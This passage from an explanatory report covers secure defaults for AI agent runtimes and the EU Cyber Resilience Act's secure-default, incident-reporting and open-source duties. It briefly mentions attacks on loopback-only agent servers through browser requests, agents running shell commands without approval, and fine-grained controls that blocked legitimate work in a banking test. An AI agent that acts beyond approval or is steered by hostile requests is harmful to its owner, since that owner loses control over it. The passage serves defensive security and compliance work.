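A secure default need not be difficult to use, as the automatic tokens on PraisonAI's generated servers show. A runtime can also stay on loopback while someone tries it out, and require a login when the owner opens it to the network. The owner is then asked only once, and the request makes sense because strangers can now reach the runtime.

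This reply is strong for missing logins but weaker for finer controls, such as separate roles, approved payees and labels for every tool. These take time to set up, and the aiAuthZ banking test shows that they can block legitimate work. ClawJacked and Paperclip showed that loopback alone is not enough either. A local server can still check which site a browser request came from and which host name it was sent to, and these checks require no work from the owner.

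### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of this argument law for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the relevant text. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes these requirements applicable, a product must go on the market with "a secure by default configuration" and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. As an exception, a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on other settings for a tailor-made product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

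Most of the Act's duties, including this one, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The clause does not define a secure default for an agent. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a server that listens on every address with login turned off. It is less clear whether the clause would rule out an agent that runs shell commands without approval on its owner's computer.

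Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines for a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available

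Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the second notification. The reports go to national security teams and ENISA, so owners may not receive a warning. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty also covers products that were already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them.

The manufacturer's duties do not apply to free, open-source software that its maker does not monetise, or to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. A maker can count as commercial without charging for the software, for example by using it as a platform for selling other services. Accepting donations counts as commercial only if they exceed the project's costs and the maker intends to profit from them.

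The Act also creates a category called open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. According to the European Commission, a steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws and severe incidents, but does not face fines under the Act. An individual maintainer cannot be a steward, because the category covers only legal persons.

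Two publishers of identical runtime code could therefore have different legal duties. A volunteer who publishes an agent for free would generally have none, while a company that sells a product built on it would be responsible for that product's default settings. Online services such as ServiceNow's generally fall under a separate EU directive unless they are part of a product the Act covers.

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. Many maintainers may not know which group they belong to. The Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act's deadline and unaware of it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).
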